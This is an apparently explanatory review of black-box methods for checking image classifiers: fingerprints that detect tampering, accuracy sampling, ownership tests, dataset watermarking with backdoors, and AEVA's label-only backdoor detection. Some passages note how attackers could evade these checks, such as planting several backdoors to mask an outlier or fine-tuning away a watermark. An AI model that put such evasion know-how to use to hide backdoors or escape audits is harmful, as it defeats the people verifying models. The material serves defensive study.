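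The proof and the search also differ slightly when K = 2. The quantity −y log y peaks at y = 1/e, or about 0.37, where its derivative, −log y − 1, is zero. Both classes can reach this peak, which leaves a probability of 0.26 for the others. The partial entropy is then 0.736, higher than the 0.693 for probabilities of 1/2 each, so IBSF's objective does not push the remaining probabilities to zero. This does not happen when K is three or more, because three probabilities of 1/e would add up to more than one, and the best available split is 1/K each.

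This does not invalidate IBSF's results for K = 2. The two selected classes still tie for the highest probability at the peak, since no other class can have a probability above 0.26. But the input does not produce the pure two-way tie described in the proof.

### What IBSF detected

Bai and his co-authors tested IBSF on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet, using a different network for each. They tested it against backdoors, trojans, flipped bits, compression and two kinds of poisoning aimed at individual samples. For each type of attack they made ten tampered models, then tested each model 100 times with fingerprints drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Each reported rate is therefore an average over 1,000 tests, but those tests cover only ten independent examples of the attack.

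The clearest evidence for larger K comes from targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which change the model's answer for a chosen sample and little else. With a single query, detection rose from 35.7% at K = 2 to 65.2% at K = 10. Both rates are below the 50% and 90% predicted for exact ties, possibly because many fingerprints are only close to a tie. But detection rose by a factor of 1.83, which is close to the predicted 1.8 and far from the 3.3 expected if detection were proportional to log K. One attack on one dataset is too little to confirm the simpler explanation based on ties.

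If a single query detects a targeted attack 65.2% of the time, five independent queries would detect it 99.5% of the time, compared with 89% if the single-query rate is 35.7%. In the experiments, five fingerprints detected every tampered model in every test when K was above 8 for the two smaller datasets and above 6 for ImageNet.

At K = 10, one IBSF fingerprint detected targeted attacks 132% more often than one from PublicCheck on CIFAR-10, 89% more often on GTSRB and 47% more often on ImageNet. In one comparison, for trojans at K = 2, SSF's detection rate was higher than IBSF's by 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on GTSRB, but IBSF overtook it as K increased. Bai and his co-authors attribute SSF's lead to the trojan's heavy effect on the last layer, whose weights SSF targets.

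### Practising on altered copies

A verifier can tamper with a few copies of the model and measure how the boundary moves instead of guessing. Bai et al. mention this option in their IBSF paper but consider it hard to optimize, so they assume random local shifts instead. *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiSentry, a method that uses altered copies.

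In MiSentry, a method described by Hoque and colleagues, the verifier first makes a "zoo" of modified versions of the original model. MiSentry then adjusts the pixels of an ordinary image to create a fingerprint, an input on which the original's predictions differ as much as possible from those of the zoo. To help fingerprints detect changes that the zoo doesn't contain, it uses meta-learning, a family of techniques for training on several tasks in a way that carries over to new ones.

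Unlike WGHT, which only selects existing images, MiSentry creates new ones, and it can be tuned on realistic attacks instead of random noise. However, someone has to make the altered copies of the model, and the fingerprints may work less well for tampering unlike any in those copies.

MiSentry also restricts the entropy of the original model's output to a range typical of ordinary images. This is meant to keep the fingerprints from standing out to a provider that looks for unusual queries, but it excludes the near-uniform outputs that IBSF searches for. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Hoque and colleagues measured a flip rate of 24.0% when the range ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of ordinary images, and 26.8% when it ran from the lowest to the highest value. The restriction therefore reduces sensitivity slightly in this setting.

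### Steeper boundaries

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, combine ties between classes with SSF's idea of finding outputs that react strongly to the weights. SDBF stands for Steep-Decision-Boundary Fingerprinting. Its fingerprints lie near parts of the boundary where the scores are especially sensitive to tampering. According to Hoque and his co-authors, the method minimizes

var(z) − λ‖z‖,

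where z is the list of logits of the K top classes, var(z) is their variance, ‖z‖ is the length of the list when treated as a vector, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Minimizing the variance makes the logits equal, which puts the input near a K-way tie. Subtracting the length rewards large logits.

Large logits probably make a test input more sensitive because of how networks produce them. The last layer multiplies its incoming activations h by its weights, so a large logit usually requires a long h. If someone changes those weights, h multiplies the change too, so a longer h moves the logits further. SSF's formula favors a long h for the same reason. Large logits do not by themselves make a boundary steep, since adding 100 to every logit, as in going from (5, 5, 1) to (105, 105, 101), leaves the probabilities unchanged.

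Both terms are necessary. If tampering shifts the gap between the top two logits by a random amount of typical size σ, and the gap is also σ, the quantization formula in the previous section gives a label flip rate of 16%. If a longer h doubles the shift while the gap stays the same, the rate rises to 31%. But doubling h alone would also double the gap (ignoring the layer's biases), leaving the flip rate at 16%. The variance term keeps the logits close together as h grows.

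SDBF also includes a Max Boundary Coverage Strategy, which spreads the fingerprints more widely over the decision boundary. Like SSF's selection by neurons, this makes them less likely to all flip or all stay the same, but boundary coverage is more directly relevant to top-1 labels.

Three of IBSF's developers also worked on SDBF. An earlier abstract of *SDBF* described existing boundary-based methods as lacking a theoretical explanation for why inputs near the boundary are more sensitive. That would include IBSF, even though IBSF has a proof. The published abstract omits the remark.

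In the SDBF paper's own ImageNet tests, SDBF's detection rate was modestly higher than IBSF's. With K = 10, a single SDBF fingerprint detected nine kinds of change between 91.4% and 96.1% of the time, 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points more often than IBSF. The value of K made a larger difference. When only the last layer had been retrained, SDBF's detection rate was 62.1% at K = 2 and 91.4% at K = 10.

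Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer even when somebody has altered the input to fool it. This tends to smooth the network's boundaries, so a method that depends on steep ones might fail. SDBF was therefore tested on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies of 92.4% and 93.3%. The last layer of each was retrained, and one fingerprint was used to test for the change, with values of K from 2 to 10. Crafting took slightly longer and detection was slightly worse at K = 2, but SDBF remained effective at larger K.

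They suggest this is because an adversarial example involves only two classes, the correct one and the attacker's target. Training on such examples smooths the boundary between pairs of classes but doesn't necessarily smooth the places where three or more meet. This would explain why only the results for K = 2 got worse. They leave the exact effect of adversarial training on these boundaries to later work. Retraining the last layer is also only one kind of tampering.

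### The five methods on the same models

The developers of each method chose their own models and attacks, so their detection rates are hard to compare. Hoque and colleagues ran all five methods on the nine classifiers mentioned earlier, which combine three network architectures (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16) with three datasets (CIFAR-100, GTSRB and ImageNet). They sent 500 fingerprints per method to each of the 30 altered versions of each classifier, or 135,000 answers per method. These results are for a provider that does not try to recognise the fingerprints.

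Pooled over all the models, 49.4% of SDBF's fingerprints changed label, compared with 45.8% for IBSF, 29.4% for PublicCheck, 20.8% for MiSentry, 13.0% for SSF and 7.1% for ordinary inputs. The rates for each kind of tampering, in percent, were:

| Change to the model | SDBF | IBSF | PublicCheck | MiSentry | SSF | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained last layer | 21.36 | 15.47 | 2.46 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
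| Targeted attack | 18.95 | 13.19 | 5.61 | 4.48 | 18.88 | 0.86 |
| Backdoor | 79.42 | 76.25 | 49.76 | 38.71 | 30.61 | 6.44 |
| Flipped bits | 48.01 | 47.24 | 25.74 | 10.02 | 0.03 | 2.33 |
| Quantized weights | 66.39 | 61.04 | 51.72 | 43.02 | 18.76 | 21.09 |
| Weights set to zero | 62.04 | 61.39 | 40.84 | 28.06 | 9.68 | 11.61 |

SDBF performs best on average and IBSF second, which supports the use of many-way ties. SDBF's lead is under one point for flipped bits and weights set to zero, and at most six points for other changes. Both methods are most useful for detecting subtle changes. SDBF's fingerprints changed label about three times as often as ordinary inputs when Hoque and his co-authors quantized the weights, but 89 times as often when they retrained the last layer. The bit-flip attack changes at most five bits in the whole network, chosen to disturb the fewest predictions, yet nearly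 half of the fingerprints from SDBF and IBSF changed label.

SSF did worse than ordinary inputs on four of the six kinds of change. It did well on targeted attacks, which alter the last-layer weights of two classes. But almost none of its fingerprints reacted to retraining the whole last layer, even though its objective focuses on those weights. This may be because the SSF objective in this comparison uses log-probabilities. The logarithm of a probability can change a lot while the probability stays negligible, for example when it doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002. An input may therefore look very sensitive by this measure and still be far from the boundary.

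PublicCheck's flip rates are consistent with its developers' claim for only some kinds of tampering. Detecting tampering 99% of the time with seven queries requires a flip rate of 48%. PublicCheck exceeded that rate for backdoors and quantization but fell well short for the other four kinds of tampering. It still did better than MiSentry on every kind, even though it needs much less access to the original model. The comparison may favour PublicCheck, because Hoque and his co-authors limited how far the other four methods could alter an image but not how far PublicCheck could.

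The order of MiSentry and PublicCheck is also less certain than the table suggests. In ImageNet tests by SDBF's developers, MiSentry beat PublicCheck on eight of nine kinds of change. Hoque and colleagues used IBSF's official code and adapted the released code for SSF and PublicCheck, but they had to write their own versions of MiSentry and SDBF, which may not perform exactly like the originals.

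How an experimenter carries out an attack can affect detection rates more than the choice of method. For a retrained last layer and a single query, SDBF's developers report detection rates of 91.4% for SDBF and 84.9% for MiSentry. Hoque and his co-authors found 21.36% and 0.50%. Both groups used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. But Hoque and his co-authors stopped training as soon as the prediction for any probe image changed, or after 5,000 steps if none did, so their altered models may have stayed much closer to the originals. Detecting changes this small with 99% confidence would take at least 20 queries with SDBF, 28 with IBSF, 185 with PublicCheck, 919 with MiSentry and 1,917 with ordinary inputs.

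## What ordinary inputs can establish about accuracy, identity and origin

Ordinary inputs are poor at detecting subtle tampering, but many questions about a model don't depend on subtle changes. A buyer may want to know how often it is right, and an owner may want to know whether a competitor is running a copy of it. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2023), in *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs*, argue that unmodified images are enough to recognise a classifier, so the verifier needs neither crafted queries nor white-box access. Crafted queries would give the wrong estimate of accuracy, because they come mostly from near the decision boundary, while the buyer cares about the data the model will receive in use.

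### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a verifier draws n inputs at random from that data and knows the correct label of each. The fraction that the model labels correctly, p̂, estimates its true accuracy p. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how often p̂ can be far from p.

For any positive t, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when exp(t Σ(Zᵢ − p)) is at least exp(tnε). A positive random quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. Because the inputs are independent, the average here is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is at most exp(t²/8), since Zᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

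P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(n(t²/8 − tε)).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk the verifier will accept, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. The formula gives 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so the verifier needs 738 labelled inputs. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 requires 18,445, because five times the precision needs 25 times as many inputs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% at ε = 0.05 increases the number much less, to 1,060.

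The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or the number of classes. It also works for any other property that each answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a reference model (which gives the flip rate) or refusing a loan. A verifier can measure ten such properties on the same inputs by allowing each a tenth of the total risk of error, which takes 1,199 inputs instead of the 738 needed for one.

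The formula covers the worst case, so a verifier often needs fewer inputs than it gives. If a model is right 95% of the time, the normal approximation requires about 73 inputs for an error of 0.05. But the verifier doesn't know the accuracy in advance. Where labels are expensive, an auditor may prefer to use proofs that reduce the sample size, which are discussed later.

All these numbers depend on four assumptions: the inputs represent the model's real work, their labels are correct, the provider answers the tester's queries the same way it answers everyone else's, and nobody trained the model on the test inputs. Training on them would make the model look better than it is.

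Even a precise estimate of a model's average accuracy gives little information about its accuracy on rare inputs. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a stop sign at night, and the model gets all of these wrong. Those errors lower its accuracy by only 0.0001. A sample of 738 images has a 7% chance of containing any of them. A sample of 18,445 has an 84% chance, but one or two errors would barely change the measured accuracy. Measuring accuracy on these images to within 0.05 takes 738 of them, and finding that many would require drawing about 7.4 million ordinary images. Collecting night-time stop signs directly is far easier if the verifier has thought of them, but the verifier can't do this for inputs that carry an attacker's secret trigger.

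### Recognising a model the verifier already has

Recognising a model is easier in one respect, because the verifier may choose which ordinary inputs to send. Maho and colleagues consider two tasks. In detection, the verifier tests whether the provider is running a particular suspected model. In identification, the verifier has no suspect and tries to determine which of many known models the provider is running. Either task can concern one exact model or a family, which consists of an original model and the variants that can be made from it with little effort, for example by compressing it.

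The experiments used 35 classifiers trained on ImageNet and 1,046 variants of them, made with ten kinds of modification, and excluded any variant that lost more than 15% of the original's accuracy. Some modifications changed the weights, while others changed the image before classification, for example by JPEG compression. The provider returned either the top-1 label or an ordered list of the top three or five classes, without probabilities.

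The easier case is a provider running a model that the verifier also has. Beforehand, the verifier records the label that every known model gives to every image in a collection. Each answer then rules out the models that would have answered differently. A greedy algorithm chooses the next image, looking only one query ahead. For detection, it picks the image expected to leave the fewest candidates outside the suspected family:

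s(x) = Σ_y N_out(x, y) · N_in(x, y) / N_in.

Here N_out(x, y) and N_in(x, y) are the numbers of remaining candidates outside and inside the family that give image x the label y, and N_in is the total number remaining inside. Suppose four candidates remain inside the family and six outside. If all four inside and two outside label an image "cat", its score is 2. If the four inside split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on another image, while five outside label it "cat" and one labels it "dog", its score is 5 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 3. The algorithm sends the first image, which has the lower score.

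Successful detection took at most three queries, and usually one. But when the verifier sees only the top-1 label, few images are enough on their own. *FBI* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, reports a share of about 0.3%, so the verifier needs a large collection to choose from. When each answer gave three or five classes, one query was always enough. Every failure involved two variants of the same original that gave identical labels on every image in the collection, and the algorithm never confused two different originals.

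Identification took about twice as many queries, up to five. The models agree too often for one query to be enough, even though one label out of a thousand can carry almost 10 bits and picking one of 35 models requires only 5.1. To separate all 35 with a single image, each model would have to give a different label. At least 34 of those labels would be wrong, and these models are right more than 70% of the time. Lower-ranked classes vary much more between models, because training rewards only the top one. When the provider returned the top five classes, a single query identified the family 90% of the time.

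### Recognising a variant nobody has seen

A provider can easily make a variant that the verifier doesn't have, and its labels may not exactly match those of any known model. Eliminating every candidate whose labels differ would then rule out the right family too. Maho and his co-authors instead measure how similar the unknown model's pattern of mistakes is to a known model's.

For each image, the verifier notes whether each model gave the correct label. Let Y be this record for the known model and Z the record for the provider's. Their mutual information, I(Y; Z), measures how much one record reveals about the other. It equals H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y, Z), where H is entropy and H(Y, Z) is the entropy of the two records taken together. The distance between the models is

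D = 1 − I(Y; Z) / H(Y, Z),

which is 0 for identical records and 1 for independent ones. For example, if each model is right on half the images and their records agree on 99% of them, D is 0.15. At 90% agreement it is already 0.64, and at 50%, which is what chance would produce, it is 1.

A likelihood-ratio test would be better in principle, but it requires knowing how the modification changes the answers, and the verifier doesn't know which modification the provider used. The verifier can still limit false accusations by measuring D between unrelated models and setting the threshold so that only 5% of those values fall below it. No similar limit exists for missed variants, because a variant can be as accurate as its original and still make very different mistakes.

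The choice of images matters here too, because every model gets the easiest images right, which makes unrelated models look alike. On the hardest images the answers are close to random, and even a variant stops resembling its original. For detection, Maho and his co-authors mostly used a mixture in which the suspected original is right on 30% of the images. The images are unmodified, so a provider that filters out doctored queries would not remove them. But they are not a random sample, so a verifier cannot reuse them to estimate accuracy with Hoeffding's formula.

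With top-1 access, 150 queries were enough to detect 95% of the models that belonged to the suspected family. Top-3 answers reduced this to 110 queries and top-5 answers to 140. After 500 queries, all three types of access worked equally well. The small benefit of longer answers is probably due more to the method than to the information available. The method reduces a top-5 list to the position of the correct class, discarding the other four names, and must then estimate 36 probabilities instead of the four needed for top-1 labels.

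In each of 20 identification trials, five of the 35 original models were hidden from the verifier to test whether it would abstain when given one of them. After 200 top-1 queries, it made no wrong identifications and abstained 10% of the time. When it could not abstain, it named the correct family in 94.7% of cases with 100 queries and 99.1% with 500. Naming the kind of modification was harder because mild variants of every kind lie close to the original.

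The results are strong for unmodified images, but the 5% false-positive rate limits how an owner can use a match. An owner who tests 100 unrelated services should expect about five false matches. The method also needs models that make mistakes, because two perfect classifiers give the same top-1 predictions whatever their origin.

### Testing what a model was trained on

A provider may have trained its own model on somebody else's data. The model's mistakes need not resemble those of any known model, so the data's owner needs other evidence that the data was used. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, watermark the dataset before releasing it. They add a small pattern to some of the images and change the labels of those images to a chosen target class. A model trained on the dataset acquires a backdoor triggered by the pattern.

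To test a suspect model, the owner adds the pattern to images from outside the target class and sends them to the model. The test needs only top-1 labels, but the marked images are not ordinary inputs. The null hypothesis is that the model does not give marked images the target label. The owner concludes that the provider used the dataset if the p-value, the probability of answers at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, is small enough.

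Li and colleagues marked 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in a 200-class subset of ImageNet, then tested each model with 100 marked images. The p-value was 0.018 or less for every model trained on the marked data. It was 1 for models trained on clean data and for models trained on marked data but tested with the wrong pattern. Marking the data reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Tests on text and graph classifiers also got every case right.

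The label-only test was much weaker than a version that used class probabilities. For one ImageNet model, the p-value was 0.016 with labels and about 10⁻²³ with probabilities. But much of this gap may come from the statistical test rather than the labels. Li and his co-authors applied a Wilcoxon test, which ranks values by size, to the class numbers. These numbers are assigned arbitrarily, yet the method works best when the target class is near the middle of the list.

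Counting target labels would avoid this problem. The backdoor in that ImageNet model worked on about 83% of marked test images. Even if a clean model gave the target label to 10% of such images, the probability that it would do so at least 83 times in 100 independent queries would be below 10⁻⁶⁰.

A small p-value shows that the backdoor is present, but not how it got there. A company that fine-tuned a published model (trained it further on new data) might have inherited the backdoor without seeing the dataset. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most on ImageNet, but it still worked on more than 60% of marked images there. Anti-backdoor learning, which detects suspicious examples during training, would protect a thief better than fine-tuning. It detected the marked images in both image datasets but failed on text and graphs. The mark also puts honest users at risk, because their models acquire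 a backdoor that anyone who learns the pattern can exploit.

*HoneyImage* (2025) compares the suspect model with a proxy model that the data owner trains without the marked images. If the suspect's loss on those images is much lower than the proxy's, the suspect was probably trained on them. Calculating the loss requires the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so this test needs access to the model's scores.

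### Calibrating a test with reference models

A single proxy model shows what an innocent model would do, but not how much innocent models vary. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of proxies. It studies language models trained on another model's scores of their answers. The scoring model slightly favours certain habits, such as one style of quotation mark, and the trained model picks them up. "Label-only" in the paper's full title refers to these training scores. The auditor reads complete written answers, so the experiments provide no evidence about detection from top-1 labels.

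The calibration would work just as well for labels. The auditor gives the suspect and M reference models, trained without the marked scores, the same test. If R of the references score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

(1 + R) / (1 + M).

This test needs no theory about how the scores are distributed, but it assumes that an innocent suspect is no more likely than a reference model to score high. That may be false if the suspect has a different design or training history. In the *Radioactive Feedback* experiments, each of the eight marked models outscored every reference model, giving p = 1/101. Forty unmarked models from other families all scored below the detection thresholds.

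In a label-only dataset test, the owner could train 100 clean classifiers, send them and the suspect the same marked images, and rank the suspect by how many target labels it returns. With 100 reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, even if the suspect returns far more target labels than any of them. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 reference models. Training 100 models is affordable for small image classifiers but not for the largest models.

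The owner should also decide what counts as a match before seeing any answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) does this for language models. Software reduces each reply to A, B, C or D, and the verifier compares the share of replies with the expected label to a threshold registered in advance. Ambiguous replies count as misses, so the verifier cannot interpret them favourably.

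### Labels that should change and labels that should last

An owner checking whether a host has altered its model wants inputs whose labels change after even the slightest modification. An owner looking for stolen copies needs labels that stay the same even if a thief fine-tunes the model or prunes it (removes some of its weights), but that differ from the labels given by models other people trained independently.

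Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, call these two requirements robustness and uniqueness. They craft inputs near, but not on, the original model's decision boundary, and treat a suspect model as a probable copy if it gives most of these inputs the same labels as the original. They preferred this to a watermark, which requires changing the owner's model and can reduce its accuracy.

The formula for flips under random noise, given earlier for quantization, shows why the distance matters. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the gap between the top two scores by a typical amount σ, and that the gap in an independently trained model differs from the original's by 10σ. These figures are only illustrative, but they give the following chances that a label differs from the original:

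| Margin in the original | Fine-tuned copy | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3σ | 0.1% | 38% |
| 30σ | almost 0% | 0.1% |

An input on the decision boundary is ideal for detecting tampering but useless for proving ownership, because its predicted label flips as often on a stolen copy as on an unrelated model. An input far from the boundary is useless for both purposes. Only inputs at an intermediate distance separate copies from independent models.

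Ordinary images can sometimes work about as well as crafted ones on both tasks. Maho and colleagues compared their method with IPGuard on ImageNet, using a faster attack to craft IPGuard's inputs. The two performed equally well on pruned and lower-precision copies. IPGuard did worse when the provider used randomized smoothing, which adds noise to several copies of each image and combines the answers. Smoothing distorts the decision boundary that IPGuard's inputs depend on. With 100 unmodified images, their method's detection rate stayed above 85% for every kind of change to the model.

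In the tamper test by Maho and colleagues, at most two ordinary images were needed to distinguish an original from its variants, except for five of the 35 models when their last layer was pruned. Twenty SSF fingerprints could not distinguish the originals from variants that used JPEG compression or lower precision. The verifier had a copy of every variant and could look up an ordinary image on which the labels differed, which a verifier facing an unknown change cannot do. This may explain the apparent conflict with Hoque and colleagues, who found that retraining the last layer changed the labels of hardly any ordinary inputs.

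Recent ownership methods still use crafted inputs. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from points where many classes meet, which IBSF and SDBF use to detect tampering, and moves slightly towards one class. With ten classes, for example, the chosen class might get a probability of 0.30 and the others about 0.08 each. No other class is close, so the predicted label is more likely to stay the same if the model is modified.

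IrisFP groups its inputs in fives, and a group counts as a match if the tested model gives enough of its inputs the same labels as the original model. Geng and his co-authors set a separate threshold for each group using nine modified copies of the original and nine independently trained models, then keep the groups that best separate the two sets. The final test uses 40 groups, or 200 queries.

The test used 120 modified copies and 120 independent models for each protected model. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. IrisFP had the highest AUC in every comparison, ranging from 0.854 to 0.963 across five datasets and three network designs. IPGuard's ranged from 0.471 to 0.823, much worse than its developers' tests had suggested.

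Adversarially trained copies were the hardest to recognise, even though the nine copies used to set the thresholds included some. For the ResNet-18 models, IrisFP's AUC on these copies was 0.929 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.545, barely better than guessing, on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Geng and his co-authors compared IrisFP with four other crafted-input methods but not with unmodified images.

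## The case that labels can reveal a backdoor without a clean copy

A buyer who has no reference model, and so no expected labels to check against, can still look for a backdoor by studying how the label changes as the input changes. Ordinary inputs rarely reveal one, because a backdoored model usually labels them correctly. But if a small trigger makes the model label any image "speed limit", then every image is a small change away from a region with that label. A clean model is much less likely to have such a region near every image. AEVA and Model X-ray both look for signs of this pattern using only top-1 labels.

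AEVA (adversarial extreme value analysis) is designed for the buyer described earlier, who has 40 clean images per class and faces an attacker who can freely poison the training data. Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker has one target class and preserves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### From a trigger to a perturbation

The buyer needs a definition of a backdoor that refers to one model only. Guo and colleagues call a model infected if a minor modification can push an arbitrary input into the target class. For a suspected class y, the buyer would therefore like to find the mask m and pattern Δ that minimize

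Σᵢ ℓ((1 − m) ⊙ xᵢ + m ⊙ Δ, y) + β‖m‖₁.

Here ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the image a high probability of belonging to y. ‖m‖₁ is the number of pixels the patch covers, and β sets how much the search penalizes a large patch. A low total means a small patch works on many images.

A verifier with the weights can search for this patch by following gradients. With labels alone, the search rarely gets started, because a random patch almost never produces class y. The labels stay the same, so the verifier can't tell which way to change the patch.

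AEVA avoids this problem by looking for a perturbation μ, a set of numbers to add to the image, instead of a patch that replaces part of it. The two are closely related. If μ = m ⊙ Δ, the patched image equals x + μ − m ⊙ x. Dropping the last term changes each masked pixel by at most 1, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If the loss changes by at most C for each unit of change in a pixel, then

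average loss with the patch ≤ average loss with μ added + C‖μ‖₀,

where ‖μ‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in μ. So if a perturbation of few pixels pushes the images into class y, a small patch does so too.

Minimizing ‖μ‖₀ is computationally intractable, so AEVA replaces it with ‖μ‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes, and minimizes

Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + μ, y) + λ‖μ‖₁.

This substitution is standard, but the new objective is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, because a perturbation can change many pixels slightly and still have a low sum. The bound itself also fails for black trigger pixels, where Δ is 0. μ is then 0 as well, so ‖μ‖₀ does not count those pixels even though the patch covers them. AEVA can still find such a patch, since μ may be negative and darken the image. The bound is therefore better treated as motivation for trying adversarial perturbations than as a guarantee about them.

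### Estimating a gradient from labels

AEVA minimizes the new objective using an estimate of how the model's confidence in y changes with each pixel. It makes this estimate at the decision boundary, where small changes to an image affect the label.

It begins with an ordinary image x and an image x_y that the model already labels y, and blends them:

x ← (1 − α)x + αx_y.

At α = 0 the input is the original image and at α = 1 it is the image from class y, so the label must switch somewhere in between. AEVA finds the switch by repeatedly halving the interval.

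It then adds small random changes δuᵢ to the blended image, with δ = 0.01, and sends each version to the model. Guo and colleagues use 200 samples for an estimate. AEVA records Sᵢ = 1 if the answer is y and Sᵢ = −1 if it is any other class. With S̄ as the average of these values, the estimated gradient is

g = (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)uᵢ.

Suppose an image has two pixels and AEVA tries the changes (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the first two give the label y and the others do not, S̄ is 0 and g is (1, 0). This means that brightening the first pixel moves the image towards y, and changing the second pixel has no effect. Far from the boundary, all the labels would agree, so each Sᵢ would equal S̄ and g would be zero.

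As δ shrinks, the expected value of g points in the same direction as the true gradient. A single estimate is much rougher because a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so 200 random directions capture on average only about 6.5% of the gradient's squared length.

### Why the perturbation gathers in one place

An adversarial perturbation usually spreads over much of the image for a clean class, but for an infected class, Guo and colleagues expect most of it to fall where the trigger goes, because changing those few pixels is the easiest way to reach the target. They measure this by dividing the absolute value of each entry in μ by the total, so that the results add up to one. If the change covered a CIFAR-10 image evenly, each entry would be about 0.0003. If it stayed within a four-by-four patch, the average entry in the patch would be 64 times larger.

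Two proofs support this idea, but neither covers deep networks. One concerns a linear model trained with squared error. As the number of poisoned examples grows without limit, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger area goes to zero, because the trained weights outside that area shrink to zero and the perturbation in a linear model always follows the weights. But a model with those weights would ignore everything except the trigger and could not classify ordinary images, whereas a real attacker has to preserve accuracy. In the experiments, only about 10% of the training data carried the trigger.

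The other proof covers kernel regression, a method that predicts from the labels of similar training examples. It shows that the perturbation outside the trigger area, averaged over many images, approaches zero as the number of poisoned examples grows. The perturbation for a single image can still be large, and AEVA examines images one at a time. In one case in the proof, the perturbation moves each pixel outside the trigger area to its average value over the data, and these changes cancel out only over many images. Very wide neural networks behave like a form of kernel regression, and Guo and colleagues offer the result as intuition for deep networks, without claiming that it applies to them directly.

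The case for AEVA therefore depends on experiments. In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10 with a four-by-four trigger, the perturbation peaked sharply in the trigger area for the infected class but not for a clean class.

### Combining peaks and looking for an outlier

The adversarial peak is the largest entry in a normalized perturbation. Peaks for the infected class reached much higher values than peaks for clean classes, but about 47% of the infected-class peaks fell within the clean range. Some images are so easy to push into another class that a perturbation can do it without using the trigger.

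One image is therefore weak evidence. But if 47% of infected peaks look clean and images are independent, the chance that five infected peaks all look clean is 0.47⁵, or about 2%. So AEVA keeps only the highest peak from a group of images, called the global adversarial peak. The true chance of a miss may be higher, because similar images can share the same weakness. The 47% also comes from a white-box study, and gradients estimated from labels are noisy, which may make infected and clean peaks even harder to tell apart.

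Taking the highest of many peaks raises the scores of clean classes too, so AEVA compares the classes of the model with one another. For each suspected class, it takes the highest peak among the 40 images from every other class and adds up these maxima to give one score. It then calculates

anomaly index = |score − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the scores from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the scores follow a normal distribution. AEVA reports a class as infected if its index exceeds 4, a threshold that its developers chose using a separate set of clean and infected models.

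Suppose nine classes score 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and the tenth scores 3.0. The median is 1.15 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.15, so the tenth class has an index of 8.3 and no other exceeds 1.2. An attacker can hide one backdoor by planting several. If five of the ten classes scored 3.0 and the rest 1.0 to 1.3, the index of the high scorers would fall to about 0.7.

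### The cost in queries

AEVA needs far more queries than the fingerprint tests, which often require fewer than ten. For CIFAR-10, it examines each of the ten classes as a suspect, using 40 images from each of the other nine, for a total of 3,600 searches. At 200 queries per gradient estimate, taking one step in every search requires 720,000 queries, plus those needed to locate the boundary. The same calculation gives 318 million for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

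The buyer can reduce this number by using images from fewer classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, AEVA still found most backdoors with images from only eight classes, which would lower the minimum to about 13 million queries. That is feasible on the buyer's own device, where queries take only computing time. At one dollar per thousand queries, though, taking one step per search would cost $13,000.

### How often AEVA succeeded

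Guo and colleagues tested AEVA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For each dataset they trained 240 clean and 240 infected models, using five network designs. They divided the infected models equally among four attacks. Two attacks used four-by-four patches as triggers, one solid and one faint. The third poisoned training images without giving them wrong labels, and the fourth used a trigger that people can barely see. The table gives the percentage of models that AEVA judged correctly. For an infected model, AEVA had to name the right target class and no other.

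| Dataset | Solid patch | Faint patch | Correctly labelled poison | Nearly invisible trigger | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3 | 100 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 96.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of at least 86.7%, which is the lowest rate in this table (52 of 60 models). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 76% to 93%. AEVA's false positive rate was highest on CIFAR-10, where it wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean models, possibly because ten classes are too few to give a reliable median and MAD.

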